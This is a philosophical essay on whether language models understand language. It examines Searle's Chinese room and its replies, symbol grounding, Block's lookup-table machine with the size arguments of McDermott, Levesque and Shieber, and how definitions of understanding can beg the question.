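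The Chinese room was meant to support the third line, and they made up a parallel case to show why it didn't. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Imagine a critic who replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. To prove it, the critic has a man stand in a dark room and pump a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it stays dark.

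Maxwell was still right. The man's magnet does make waves, but he moves it about a million billion times too slowly for human eyes to detect them. The critic could have found this out only by investigating light, and in the 1860s his argument would have sounded convincing. The Churchlands concluded that a room that seems empty of meaning is no better evidence about meaning than the dark room is about light. They agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese and that passing the Turing test isn't enough for conscious intelligence, but they denied that his argument established this.

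Searle replied that the two cases differ in kind because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists could discover, while formal symbols have none beyond bringing about the next step when the machine runs. Further research would not reveal any others. He added that if the Churchlands meant the physics of the computer, their analogy worked, but they had given up strong AI, whose supporters hold that the hardware is irrelevant.

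This reply depends on what "irrelevant" means. A clock can be made of brass or plastic, so in one sense the material doesn't matter, but a drawing of the gears won't tell the time. A supporter of strong AI can likewise say that a program may run on any material but has to *run*, and that a running program is a physical process in which each state causes the next. Searle has to show that no such pattern of causes could ever amount to understanding. He admits that the third line is "true by definition" at one level, because he uses "syntax" for what has no meaning of its own. But that definition leaves the first line open to challenge, because a running computer might have more than syntax.

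The Churchlands' charge therefore holds, and Searle has the burden of proof at this step, though not permanently. Physicists came to accept Maxwell's idea because light and electromagnetic waves turned out to match in one property after another. People who think that computation produces understanding need comparable evidence, and the luminous room doesn't provide it.

Searle had one further argument for the third line. He imagined getting bored in the room and treating the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols settles whether the room is then thinking about Chinese hamburgers, chess or shares, he said, so they have no meaning of their own. This gives a reason for the conclusion instead of just repeating it. The argument is easier to answer if the symbols are connected to something outside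 the room.

The Churchlands thought that brain-like networks, with many simple units working in parallel, would escape the argument even if it were sound, because such networks don't work by following rules for symbols. Searle replied with a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a network. He argued that nobody in the gym would understand Chinese, and that a man with a rule book could do any computation that a parallel network does, one step at a time. The Churchlands answered that no neuron in a brain understands English either. They added that a faithful copy of a brain, with its 10¹¹ neurons and over 10³ connections to each, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 earths. They thought that if someone did assemble it, we should presume that it would think. Language models are neural networks, but they run on ordinary digital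 computers, so calling them networks doesn't answer Searle's point that the same computation can be done step by step. Whether they understand still depends on whether he was right about computation in general.

### Contact with the world

Those who make the *robot reply* to Searle agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what words mean. They propose to give it a body with cameras, arms and legs, so that it can learn about hamburgers much as a child does. Their idea is that if one character arrives whenever a camera is facing a hamburger, and handing back another makes a mechanical arm pick the hamburger up, it would be perverse to read those characters as chess moves.

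Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know that, and he still understands only the rules. The systems reply still applies, since nobody expected the man in the robot's head to be the one who understands. Searle also pointed out that accepting the robot reply means giving up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on more than a program. He was right, but many people are happy to give up strong AI, and they can hold that a language model lacks something that a robot running a similar program might have.

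Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, defended Searle against the systems reply and also endorsed a version of the robot reply. He called the difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, with no other language to help you, each character would lead only to more characters. For any of them to mean something to you, at least some would need a connection to things that doesn't depend on further symbols, such as the ability to recognise a horse by sight.

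Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller made a related case against language models in 2020, using a story about an octopus. Bender (2025) summarises the reasoning in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a set of lecture slides. A language pairs forms with meanings, but a language model's training text gives it only the forms. The octopus is an intelligent learner in the same position, and it learns only patterns in form. She thinks children are not a counterexample, because they learn to speak among other people, in shared situations.

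The octopus's cleverness matters to the argument because what the octopus lacks is evidence, and greater intelligence wouldn't help. It may learn from enough messages about rain that "umbrella" often comes soon after "rain", but it lives under the sea and has nothing to connect either word to.

The best reply is that text has a causal link to the world through its authors, and a model trained on text inherits that link. People wrote "rain" because it was raining, or because they hoped it would or remembered that it had. Human readers rely on such links all the time too. Someone who has read about Socrates but never met him can wonder whether he was married, and is wondering about Socrates himself, because a long chain of writers and speakers goes back to people who knew him.

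Some of Searle's critics made a similar point about the room. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts, they noted that the symbols are Chinese writing and mean something whether or not the man knows it. Searle answered that this meaning is only *derived*, because it depends on the people outside who can read Chinese, just as the meaning of a road sign depends on drivers. Understanding, he argued, requires *intrinsic* intentionality, which doesn't depend on an observer.

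The appeal to causal history works well against the claim that a model's words aren't about anything, but it is a much weaker argument that the model understands them. Someone who overhears the word "boson" at a party can ask what a boson is, and his question will be about bosons, even though he understands almost nothing about them. To understand more, he would have to learn what bosons do and how they differ from other particles. Anyone who claims that machines understand has to show that a model can learn that sort of thing from text.

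Sceptics can't assume that the octopus is unable to learn about the world from messages alone, though. What people write about rain depends on how rain behaves, so some of the patterns in their messages match patterns in the weather. The octopus might learn a good deal about rain from these without ever experiencing it. Saying that it learns "only" patterns in form assumes that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of the world, which the believer disputes. As with the spoons, the sceptic has a stronger case that the octopus doesn't know how rain feels than that it doesn't know how rain behaves.

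Bender's recent statements put more weight on communication. In the 2025 slides she insists that "the meaning is not in the text". For example, one person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A friend says yes. "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," says the first, and the friend objects that she never said that. We can't tell from the words alone what the friend meant to commit herself to. For Bender, communication is something people do together to convey and recognise intentions, and machines aren't designed to take part in it.

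In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says that language models are more complex than ELIZA but are fundamentally "only manipulating linguistic form". She argues that to make sense of any text, readers have to imagine a mind behind it and ask what that mind was trying to convey. They do this by reflex, so they also do it with chatbots, "imagining a mind that isn't there".

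If she is right about how people read, their feeling that a chatbot understands them is poor evidence that it does, because they would have that feeling whether or not it understood. For the same reason, the feeling doesn't show that the mind is missing. For that she relies on the premise about form, and the article itself mentions a complication. After the first round of training, developers adjust models using people's ratings of their output. A rater who knows that an answer about rain is wrong can mark it down, so the weather has some influence on the model through the ratings.

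She also objects to people who take for granted that brains are computers. She wrote that the AI researcher Gary Marcus begged the question of whether the brain is best understood as processing information when he called it "a biological computer". Anyone who argues for machine understanding from this premise does need to defend it. But the premise might not settle much, since Searle accepted that brains are computers in a trivial sense and still denied that a program was enough for understanding.

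Agüera y Arcas used the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to develop concepts. In the 2025 slides, Bender replies that he can't show that language models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison dehumanises deafblind people. Agüera y Arcas's narrower point about the senses doesn't depend on models having inner lives. But it doesn't show that a model trained only on text can develop concepts, because Keller could touch things and had people around her.

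### Consciousness and the chatbot that passes every test

Searle relied increasingly on consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he identified intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality, and by 2010 he described the Chinese room as proof that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change. Understanding and consciousness might each exist without the other. A robot could have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language, and perhaps a program could create understanding without experience.

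The case for tying understanding to awareness begins with the experience of following a conversation. If you know French and your friend doesn't, you can follow a French radio bulletin that she hears only as noise. In much the same way, Searle knows without testing himself that he doesn't understand the Chinese. These examples can suggest that understanding *is* this sort of awareness of meaning, and that a thing with no awareness could at best imitate it.

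But people understand many things they aren't aware of at the time. A sleeping translator still understands French, and Wittgenstein's B could continue his series without any special experience. A sceptic can claim instead that anything that understands must at least be capable of experience. That claim allows for the sleeping translator, but it needs its own argument, because the contrast between news and noise no longer supports it directly.

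*Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) uses a thought experiment to find out which requirement for understanding people have in mind. It imagines a chatbot called Z, which runs on ordinary hardware and only performs mathematical operations on its input. Anyone can inspect its code, training data and parameters. Z excels on every existing language test and on every test anyone will ever devise, but seemingly has no experiences. It is modelled on the philosophers' *zombie*, a being that is physically identical to a human but feels nothing. The paper then asks whether Z understands.

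Goldstein and Stanovsky expect one group to say that Z understands, and they call what this group has in mind *functional understanding*. A system functionally understands a task if it does the task at least as well as a human expert. By this definition, chess engines understand chess. Those who say Z doesn't understand have *conscious understanding* in mind, which requires both functional understanding and consciousness. Both groups could agree that Z has functional understanding but not conscious understanding. They would still disagree about which kind should be called simply "understanding", and no test of Z could help them with that. Goldstein and Stanovsky don't say which answer is correct, but they want researchers to stop treating two different aims as one.

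Separating the two definitions is useful, but neither is very good. An ordinary club player understands chess fairly well but doesn't play like an expert, so under the first definition he lacks functional understanding. The definition of conscious understanding doesn't require any link between the consciousness and the task. Under that definition, a machine that played perfect chess and felt only a faint warmth would consciously understand chess, which can't be what Searle wanted.

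Goldstein and Stanovsky also reduce the dispute to consciousness too quickly. They say that anyone who denies that Z understands must think understanding requires consciousness, since only consciousness separates zombies from humans. That is true of the philosophers' zombie, which has a human body and brain, but Z has neither. Someone could deny that Z understands on the grounds that it has never had contact with the things it talks about. Goldstein and Stanovsky count Bender among those who tacitly require consciousness, based on a 2021 passage which says that people who talk to each other share common ground and model each other's mental states. That passage is about beliefs and intentions and doesn't mention feelings.

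They do consider people who would answer "it depends how Z works". On this view, consciousness doesn't matter, but Z might still be a fraud if it relies on accidental regularities in its training text or looks up its answers in an enormous memory. They reply that such a fraud would get some questions wrong and be caught, because an accidental regularity fails in some cases and a finite memory can't hold the unlimited number of things that people can say. If that is right, nothing could pass every test by cheating, although the philosopher Ned Block had already imagined a machine that was meant to do so.

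## The view that what matters is how the answers are produced

Block's machine holds a ready-made reply to anything someone could type to it in an hour. He sketched a version of it in 1978, and in 1981 he used it to defend what he called *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* he argued that two systems could behave the same way in every situation they met or might have met, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he meant roughly having thought or reason, so most of what he said applies to understanding too.

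### Improving the behavioural definition

Before attacking the behavioural view, Block tried to improve it. In its crudest version, being intelligent means passing Turing's test. He objected that this treats a measuring instrument as infallible. If a machine failed because of a loose cable, it would make no sense to ask whether it was intelligent anyway. He thought it better to define intelligence as a disposition to respond in certain ways if tested. The test can then give the wrong result, since a machine may fail because of the cable or pass by luck.

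Relying on a human judge is also a problem. A judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, or accept a mindless one because he was gullible, as many of ELIZA's users were. Block thought it silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are, so he removed the judge and required only that the replies be "sensible". He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without begging the question, but he let the behaviourist use the word because he thought the behaviourist's definition of intelligence would fail anyway.

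He also had to deal with some well-known objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that what a belief or desire leads people to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. Somebody who wants an ice cream won't reach for it if she thinks it is axle grease. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who felt pain but were so stoical that they had no disposition to show it. Similarly, an intelligent prisoner might play dumb because he thinks it safer, and a paralysed woman can't reply at all.

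Block's solution was to replace "disposition" with "capacity". The prisoner could answer sensibly if he wanted to, and the woman could if her muscles worked. Faking intelligence perfectly seems impossible, because anyone who could do it, whatever people said to him, would apparently have to be intelligent. Under the improved definition, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, whether or not an examiner thinks of the right questions.

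### Looking up the next line

To refute this definition, Block asks us to imagine every series of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of these series is finite too, though enormous. A large team of programmers picks out the ones that read as conversations in which one speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. They then record the conversations on tape.

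Suppose somebody types, "Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one?" The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with exactly that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line, perhaps an explanation of how metal carries heat away from the hand. When the person types, "What about in a sauna?", the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

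The programmers could in principle do the same for a test of any fixed length. Block thought they could even do it for a robot with senses. An intelligent creature might have eyes that deliver only black-and-white pictures made of dots, and only a finite number of sequences of such pictures are possible in a given time. So the programmers could list those sequences, with a suitable movement for each.

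The machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it is intelligent by the improved definition. But Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it is replaying one that a programmer thought of and put on the tape.

Block compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought up. But a radio can't answer on its own, because the person at the other end has to hear each question. The machine answers without its programmers hearing the questions, so it does have the capacity that the definition requires. If Block is right that it has no intelligence, the definition is wrong.

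### Whether Block has rigged the definition

Block doesn't define intelligence in a way that excludes machines, because he thinks a machine could be intelligent. He expected its engineers to equip it with ways of learning and solving problems. He thought the intelligence would then be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents did a lot to produce it. His argument doesn't mention consciousness either.

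Block also warned against requiring intelligent beings to think as humans do. If we met Martians, enjoyed their films and wrote for their journals, and then found out that their minds work on quite different principles from ours, he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they weren't intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing sensible replies, but it doesn't limit intelligence to a single way of producing them.

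A behaviourist might still object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligence" by adding a condition about what goes on inside, when we normally judge it by what somebody can do. Block answered with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and holds his own, and everyone thinks he is a genius. Then they learn that he has black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. The spectators take back their praise without adopting a new definition of intelligence, because they already accepted that a performance can mislead when it only reproduces somebody else's intelligence.

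This argument is fair because a person with no opinion about machines can agree about Jones. A behaviourist could reply that Jones's trick would show up in his behaviour if he played only one opponent. The lookup machine is a better example for Block, since nothing anyone types during the hour will expose it.

Block is vaguer about what the machine lacks. He called it "richness" of information processing, suggested that it might have to do with applying general principles, and admitted that he couldn't say much more. He thought he didn't need to, since we can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive even if we have no better one. That is true, but it means psychologism is little help in judging a system that is neither a lookup table nor anything like a person.

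Towards the end of the paper, Block went further and imagined a robot that behaves exactly like you because its computer contains a description of your psychology and deduces what you would say. He suggested that the robot wouldn't be thinking your thoughts, only manipulating descriptions of them. This is much closer to Searle's Chinese room argument, and it does assume something that a believer in machine understanding would dispute. Block later said the claim went too far, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber reports in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). The lookup table argument doesn't depend on it.

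### Whether the fault shows in what the machine says

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that this is because of faults in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports some version of behaviourism. He takes from Wittgenstein the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, internal processes may be chaotic.

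One peculiarity of the machine's behaviour is that it cannot discuss events that took place after the programmers finished. Block replied that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for twenty-five years. A more serious peculiarity is that the machine runs out of responses after an hour. Block answered that people run out too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred.

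A natural objection is that death only interrupts a person's ability to talk, while the machine's ability was limited from the start. Block accepted that there is probably a sense in which people could go on talking for ever and the machine couldn't. But to explain that sense, we have to separate the part of the mind that handles language from memory, motives and emotions, and say what that part would do with unlimited memory. That is a theory about inner mechanisms, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

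A less strict behaviourist might accept a little theory, but he would still have to explain why falling silent after an hour shows that the machine understood nothing *during* the hour. A physicist who died of an illness before the hour was over would fall silent too, but she would understand the spoons until then. If the behaviourist says that she would have gone on talking without the illness, Block can say that the machine would have gone on with a longer tape. He even imagined programmers who keep adding to the tape for ever without seeing any of the questions. The obvious difference between the physicist and the machine is how they arrive at their answers, so it is hard to explain the machine's lack of understanding by its behaviour alone.

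### What the table would have to contain

The computer scientist Drew McDermott suspected that people agree with Block because they haven't thought about what such a table would be like. His paper *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) treats the table as a tree of possible conversations. At each of the judge's turns, the tree has a branch for every message the judge could type, and each branch leads to a single reply.

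The tree must store the timing of each reply as well as its words. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge could detect a machine that did both at the same speed. Names are a bigger problem. If the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later, the tree needs a set of later conversations in which Aunt Bertha remembers "Pradeep", another set for "Fred", and so on for every name he might give. A sensible programmer would store the name once and insert it where needed, but McDermott doesn't allow this because somebody who uses enough of these shortcuts is doing AI research rather than making a lookup table.

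If a message can have up to 500 characters, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. McDermott cut this to about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ by requiring mostly common words. But the observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than an atom), so even the branches for the judge's first message wouldn't fit at one per cubic Planck length. McDermott estimated that the whole tree for an hour with about fifty exchanges would have around 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ points, though his own figures multiply out to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

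Something also has to produce all these replies. McDermott first imagines an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live from another room, which is obviously cheating. Next, a crowd of actors stays one step ahead of the judge by preparing a reply to every possible next message. Another crowd stays two steps ahead, and so on, until the actors have recorded the whole tree in advance. Since it is still cheating at every stage, he refuses to accept a table made by actors as a candidate for the test. Block can agree that the intelligence belongs to the actors. And anyone who disqualifies a machine because of where its replies came from is no longer judging it by its behaviour alone.

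McDermott himself proposes that a computer could produce the table. He imagines that cognitive science succeeds and somebody writes a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, apart perhaps from conscious experience. The program reads a message, reacts to it, updates its beliefs and waits for the next one. Programmers often speed up their code with a compiler, which can work out some results in advance. With unlimited space, a compiler could work out the program's reaction to every possible first message, then to every possible second message, and so on for the whole hour. It could then replace all the reasoning with the equivalent of Block's table, a list of instructions about what to print after each possible sequence of messages from the judge.

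No step in this process changes the program's replies, and McDermott sees no plausible step at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that nobody can dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too. But small steps can add up, just as a man can go bald without there being a particular hair whose loss made him bald. A second objection is that the compiler finds the replies by running the program's reasoning on every possible message. If the program thinks, the thinking happens then, and the table only records the results, so it is a recording of the program just as the other table was a recording of the actors.

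But McDermott is right that the tree by itself doesn't show that a program is stupid. Anyone could draw such a tree for any deterministic program that talks for an hour, no matter how brilliant it was. The tree gives the program's reply at each point but doesn't show how the program produces it, and Block would say that this is what we need to know.

### Adding twenty numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the AI researcher Hector Levesque used an example from arithmetic to show why size matters. He imagined a man in a room who can't add. People outside hand him a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to use a book to find the total and hand it back.

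"Book A" has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels. The man follows the numbers on his list to the right place and copies out the total he finds there. Levesque assumes that the man isn't adding, any more than he would be if he phoned a friend for the answer.

Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, even though a list of twenty numbers fits easily on one page. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque supposed, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The usual estimate for the observable universe is only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each would have to hold 10¹²⁰. An incomplete book wouldn't help. If it had 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could then build, the chance of finding a random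 list in it would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

"Book B" is more like a pamphlet. It has a table of a hundred entries that gives the sum of any two digits, and four short procedures:

1. Look up two digits in the table.
2. Use the first procedure to add one digit to a three-digit number.
3. Use the second procedure over and over to add up a column of twenty digits, together with anything carried from the previous column.
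4. Go through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. At the final column, write down the whole total.

Three digits are always enough for a column's total, because twenty nines come to 180 and the carry is never more than 19. With these procedures, a hundred stored sums can replace 10²⁰⁰. Levesque claims that a man who memorises Book B has really learned to add, and that with perhaps one more page he could add a list of any length.

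Book B also contains a lookup table, and anyone who has memorized that eight sevens are fifty-six is using a stored answer too. Levesque even accepts a version with a huge table for the sums of pairs of ten-digit numbers, which he describes as adding in base 10¹⁰. So storing some answers doesn't show that a system is faking. The man with Book B can add because he can break an unfamiliar list of numbers into small sums he knows and combine the results.

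Levesque concludes that nobody could produce the twenty-number totals without adding, and asks why a long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese should be any easier to fake. His argument against memorisation is convincing. But his stronger conclusion depends partly on a broad use of the word "addition", which he would apply to any general procedure that takes the numbers apart and combines the results. We have no comparable account of conversation, and there may be ways to converse that involve neither looking up whole replies nor understanding. Levesque also allows that the man may not realise he is adding, or even that the marks are numbers, so Searle could agree that the man has learned to add and still deny that he understands what a sum is.

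### What a pass would prove

Shieber applied the size argument to conversation. He grants that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks passing can be a statistical proof that a machine has the kind of process Block said was missing, or at least enough of it to answer Block's objection. The idea comes from *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which someone checks a claim by asking unpredictable questions until a cheat would be extremely unlikely to have answered them all.

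For example, a friend says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola. You flip a coin before each pour to decide which one to give her, and she names it correctly twenty times in a row. If she were guessing, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The result doesn't logically guarantee that she can taste the difference, but it would be odd to want that guarantee.

To see what this means for a lookup table, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could keep going. He estimated that spoken English carries about five bits of information per word, as if each word were a choice between 32 equally likely ones. At 200 words a minute this comes to about 17 bits a second, so the number of different things that people could have said doubles roughly every 0.06 seconds. The machine needs at least one bit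 of storage for each of them. If it can store N bits and speech carries β bits a second, the longest test it can pass, in seconds, is

t = log₂(N) / β

Shieber began with extremely generous assumptions, letting the machine use the whole universe for storage and keep one bit in every cubic Planck length. It could sustain a conversation for about 37 seconds. The length of the conversation grows with the logarithm of the storage, so a store with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds, or about two words.

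A machine of that size would also have to wait billions of years for signals from its more distant parts. When Shieber accounted for the speed of light, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. It fell to about 18 when he used a stricter physical bound, which ties storage to a region's surface area, not its volume. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would cover 5.6 seconds of conversation, or fewer than twenty words.

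In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber says he assumes nothing beyond "the brute laws of physics". His argument also depends on his estimates of how much information people convey when they speak, but these could be quite wrong without affecting the result much. If the true rate were half as high, the limits would roughly double, and the machine still couldn't last a minute once the travel time of signals is counted.

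A real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever people bring up must be using the same stored material to answer many different questions, rather than looking up whole conversations. We can know this about its inner workings from its behaviour and some arithmetic.

### Why Block isn't worried about size

Block had already estimated that the table for an hour's test might require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations, more than there are particles in the universe, but he argued that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. If matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the tapes might fit inside a head there, and the machine would still have no intelligence.

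Levesque called this kind of possibility "vacuous", but it matters for a definition of understanding. Suppose a strictly enforced law made every widow wear black and forbade everyone else to wear it. Black clothes would then be perfect evidence that a woman was a widow, but they wouldn't be what made her one. Block's machine likewise shows that understanding doesn't consist in the capacity to give sensible replies, even if nothing without understanding could have that capacity in practice.

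A behaviourist could try adding the size limit to the definition of intelligence. This proposal, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The definition excludes the lookup table, but Block pointed out that it does so by setting a condition on how the system produces its replies, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism.

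His argument is much weaker against people who use behaviour as evidence. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed at most that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. A machine that could not exist in the actual world is not a counterexample to that claim. Shieber's calculation lets Turing's supporters answer the lookup table objection, but Shieber notes that some other argument against the test might still succeed.

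Block suggested that a machine could fake understanding with less storage by combining a relatively small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He pointed out that it would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott replied that nobody has ever shown how a few tricks could substantially reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, so the burden of proof is on anyone who says they could. That seems right, but a system that works without the table doesn't necessarily understand what it is talking about, because Shieber's calculation excludes only one kind of process.

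It also applies only if the questions are unpredictable. An examiner who asks the same thousand questions every year can't rule out memorisation, because a thousand answers are few enough to memorise.

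## When a definition begs the question and when a concept is reified

Block rejected one definition of intelligence without offering a complete one in its place. Deciding whether a particular machine understands requires at least a rough definition, and sceptics and believers usually start from different ones. Whether a definition begs the question depends on what it is used for.

Some definitions are stipulations, which state how someone will use a word. A hotel may define a child as a guest under twelve and charge a thirteen-year-old full price, but it hasn't discovered that he is an adult. Stipulations can be convenient or confusing, but they can't be false. Dictionary definitions report how people already use a word, so they can be checked against what people say and write, and may turn out to be false.

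A definition can also propose what something really is. The first biologists who denied that whales were fish were making a claim about what whales are, not reporting usage, since English speakers then called whales fish, and not inventing a private meaning. Whales breathe air, have warm blood and suckle their young, and grouping them with cows explains more about them than grouping them with herring. A proposal like this can be wrong, so it needs reasons.

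It is a mistake to stipulate a meaning and then draw a conclusion that only a proposal could support. A sceptic may say, "By 'understanding' I mean something that only living things do." Nobody can object to that, but she can't then conclude that a language model's advice about heat must be unreliable because the model doesn't understand heat. She needs evidence about the model for that. A believer makes the same mistake if he stipulates that understanding means getting the answers right on a certain test, then concludes that the model will cope with questions unlike those on the test.

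### Persuasive definitions

"Understanding" is hard to define dispassionately because it is also a word of praise. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term *persuasive definition* for a definition that changes what a word describes but keeps its emotional force, in order to change people's attitudes. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his example, in which A and B discuss a friend. A says the friend has little education and no subtlety of mind, and so lacks culture. B replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and therefore has a far deeper culture than many better-educated people. The word "culture" is vague enough for B to redefine it this way, and the friend receives the admiration attached to the word.

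Stevenson attributed the persuasive definition to B, but ICAR objects that A is trying to persuade too. A's definition also makes a vague word more precise, it denies that the friend is cultured, and it seems neutral only because it is traditional. In arguments about machines, both sides likewise want to control the meaning of "understanding", a word that people respect. One person says that real understanding takes a life among other people, and another says that understanding was never more than giving good answers.

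A definition can be persuasive and still be right. The more serious complaint is that it is ad hoc, meaning that someone made it up to get a particular result in a particular case. ICAR describes a parent whose son spent the whole weekend on his history work. The parent says that schoolwork is good if the pupil is engaged and works hard, while the teacher says that its value depends on the knowledge in it. The parent wants a better mark for his son, but he may also have a reasonable view about education. One way to test whether his definition is ad hoc is to ask him what mark a muddled essay should get if somebody else's child worked on it all weekend.

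### Three checks

We can examine a definition of understanding in the same way, without guessing at anybody's motives, by asking three questions about the condition it sets:

1. Is there a reason for the condition that comes from cases other than machines? Somebody who is undecided about machines could accept such a reason, so an argument that relies on it doesn't beg the question.
2. Does the person who proposes the condition apply it equally to people and animals? If he excuses people who fail to meet it, he doesn't really think that understanding requires it.
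3. Could a machine meet the condition, at least in principle? If not, it makes an excluding definition, which settles the matter before anybody looks at a machine.

A definition that no machine could meet can still be a good one. No machine could be a grandmother, but nobody thinks the definition of "grandmother" is rigged, because people arrived at it by thinking about families. But a definition that excludes machines has to be justified entirely by reasons drawn from cases that don't involve machines.

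Here is how five proposed conditions for understanding do:

| Condition | Reason from other cases? | Equal treatment of people and animals? | Could a machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of living tissue | Weak: people who know Chinese are no more alive than people who don't | Yes, but every person and animal passes | Not an ordinary computer, but perhaps a device grown from living cells |
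| Accompanied by experience | Yes: following a language feels different from hearing noise | Only if it makes room for people who are asleep | Nobody knows |
| Connected to the world | Yes: a Chinese dictionary alone won't teach anyone Chinese | Only if learning from books counts for machines as it does for people, or there is a reason why not | Yes, for example a robot with cameras |
| Containing a world model | Yes: one student memorises a proof and another works it out | Yes, if it allows for gaps like those in people's knowledge | Yes, and researchers can look for one |
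| Answering any question in a domain sensibly | Yes: examiners ask follow-up questions to catch out students who have memorised | Not as a requirement, since animals can't answer questions | Yes |

Living tissue is the weakest candidate for a defining feature of understanding. Everything we know of that understands anything is made of it, but that doesn't help explain why one person understands Chinese and her neighbour doesn't. Living tissue might still be a precondition for understanding. Human violinists need oxygen, but nobody would include oxygen in the definition of playing the violin. A sceptic about machine understanding would have to show that being alive contributes something to understanding that a machine couldn't get in another way. Until she does, someone who believes machines can understand can fairly accuse her of begging the question.

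Experience is a better candidate, because it differs between someone who follows a conversation in French and someone who hears only noise. The sceptic still has to support her further claim that machines lack it.

The argument about contact with the world is mostly about what counts as contact. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, observes that people who think of understanding as a mapping between words and meanings often imply that humans have special access to meaning, which would treat humans and machines unequally. But he notes that Bender and Koller, who told the story of the octopus, allow for meaning in models that connect words with images. A machine could therefore meet their condition.

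It is harder to treat people and machines equally with reading. A historian who has never seen ancient Rome can understand a great deal about it from documents. If reading them counts as contact with Rome, the sceptic has to explain why a model's training on the same documents doesn't. The sceptic might say that the historian had already seen streets, crowds and fires, and could use that experience to make sense of the documents. That is a good answer, and it doesn't assume anything about machines in particular.

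Moore prefers a condition about internal representations because he thinks a person who blurts out the right answer without thinking hasn't understood the question. He acknowledges that a thermostat also represents the temperature, though not in a way that resembles a person's representation of it. So anyone who requires a world model has to say how much it must contain. Moore asks for a representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended, and he says he is concerned with human language understanding, not every possible kind. A machine that represented heat in an unfamiliar way and predicted it perfectly might fail his standard, but it wouldn't follow that the machine didn't understand heat.

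The behavioural condition seems to work well, at least if the believer doesn't require everything that understands to answer questions. A dog may understand that its owner is about to go out, but it can't answer questions about it. Believers usually claim only that giving sensible answers is *enough* for understanding, and a machine could certainly do that.

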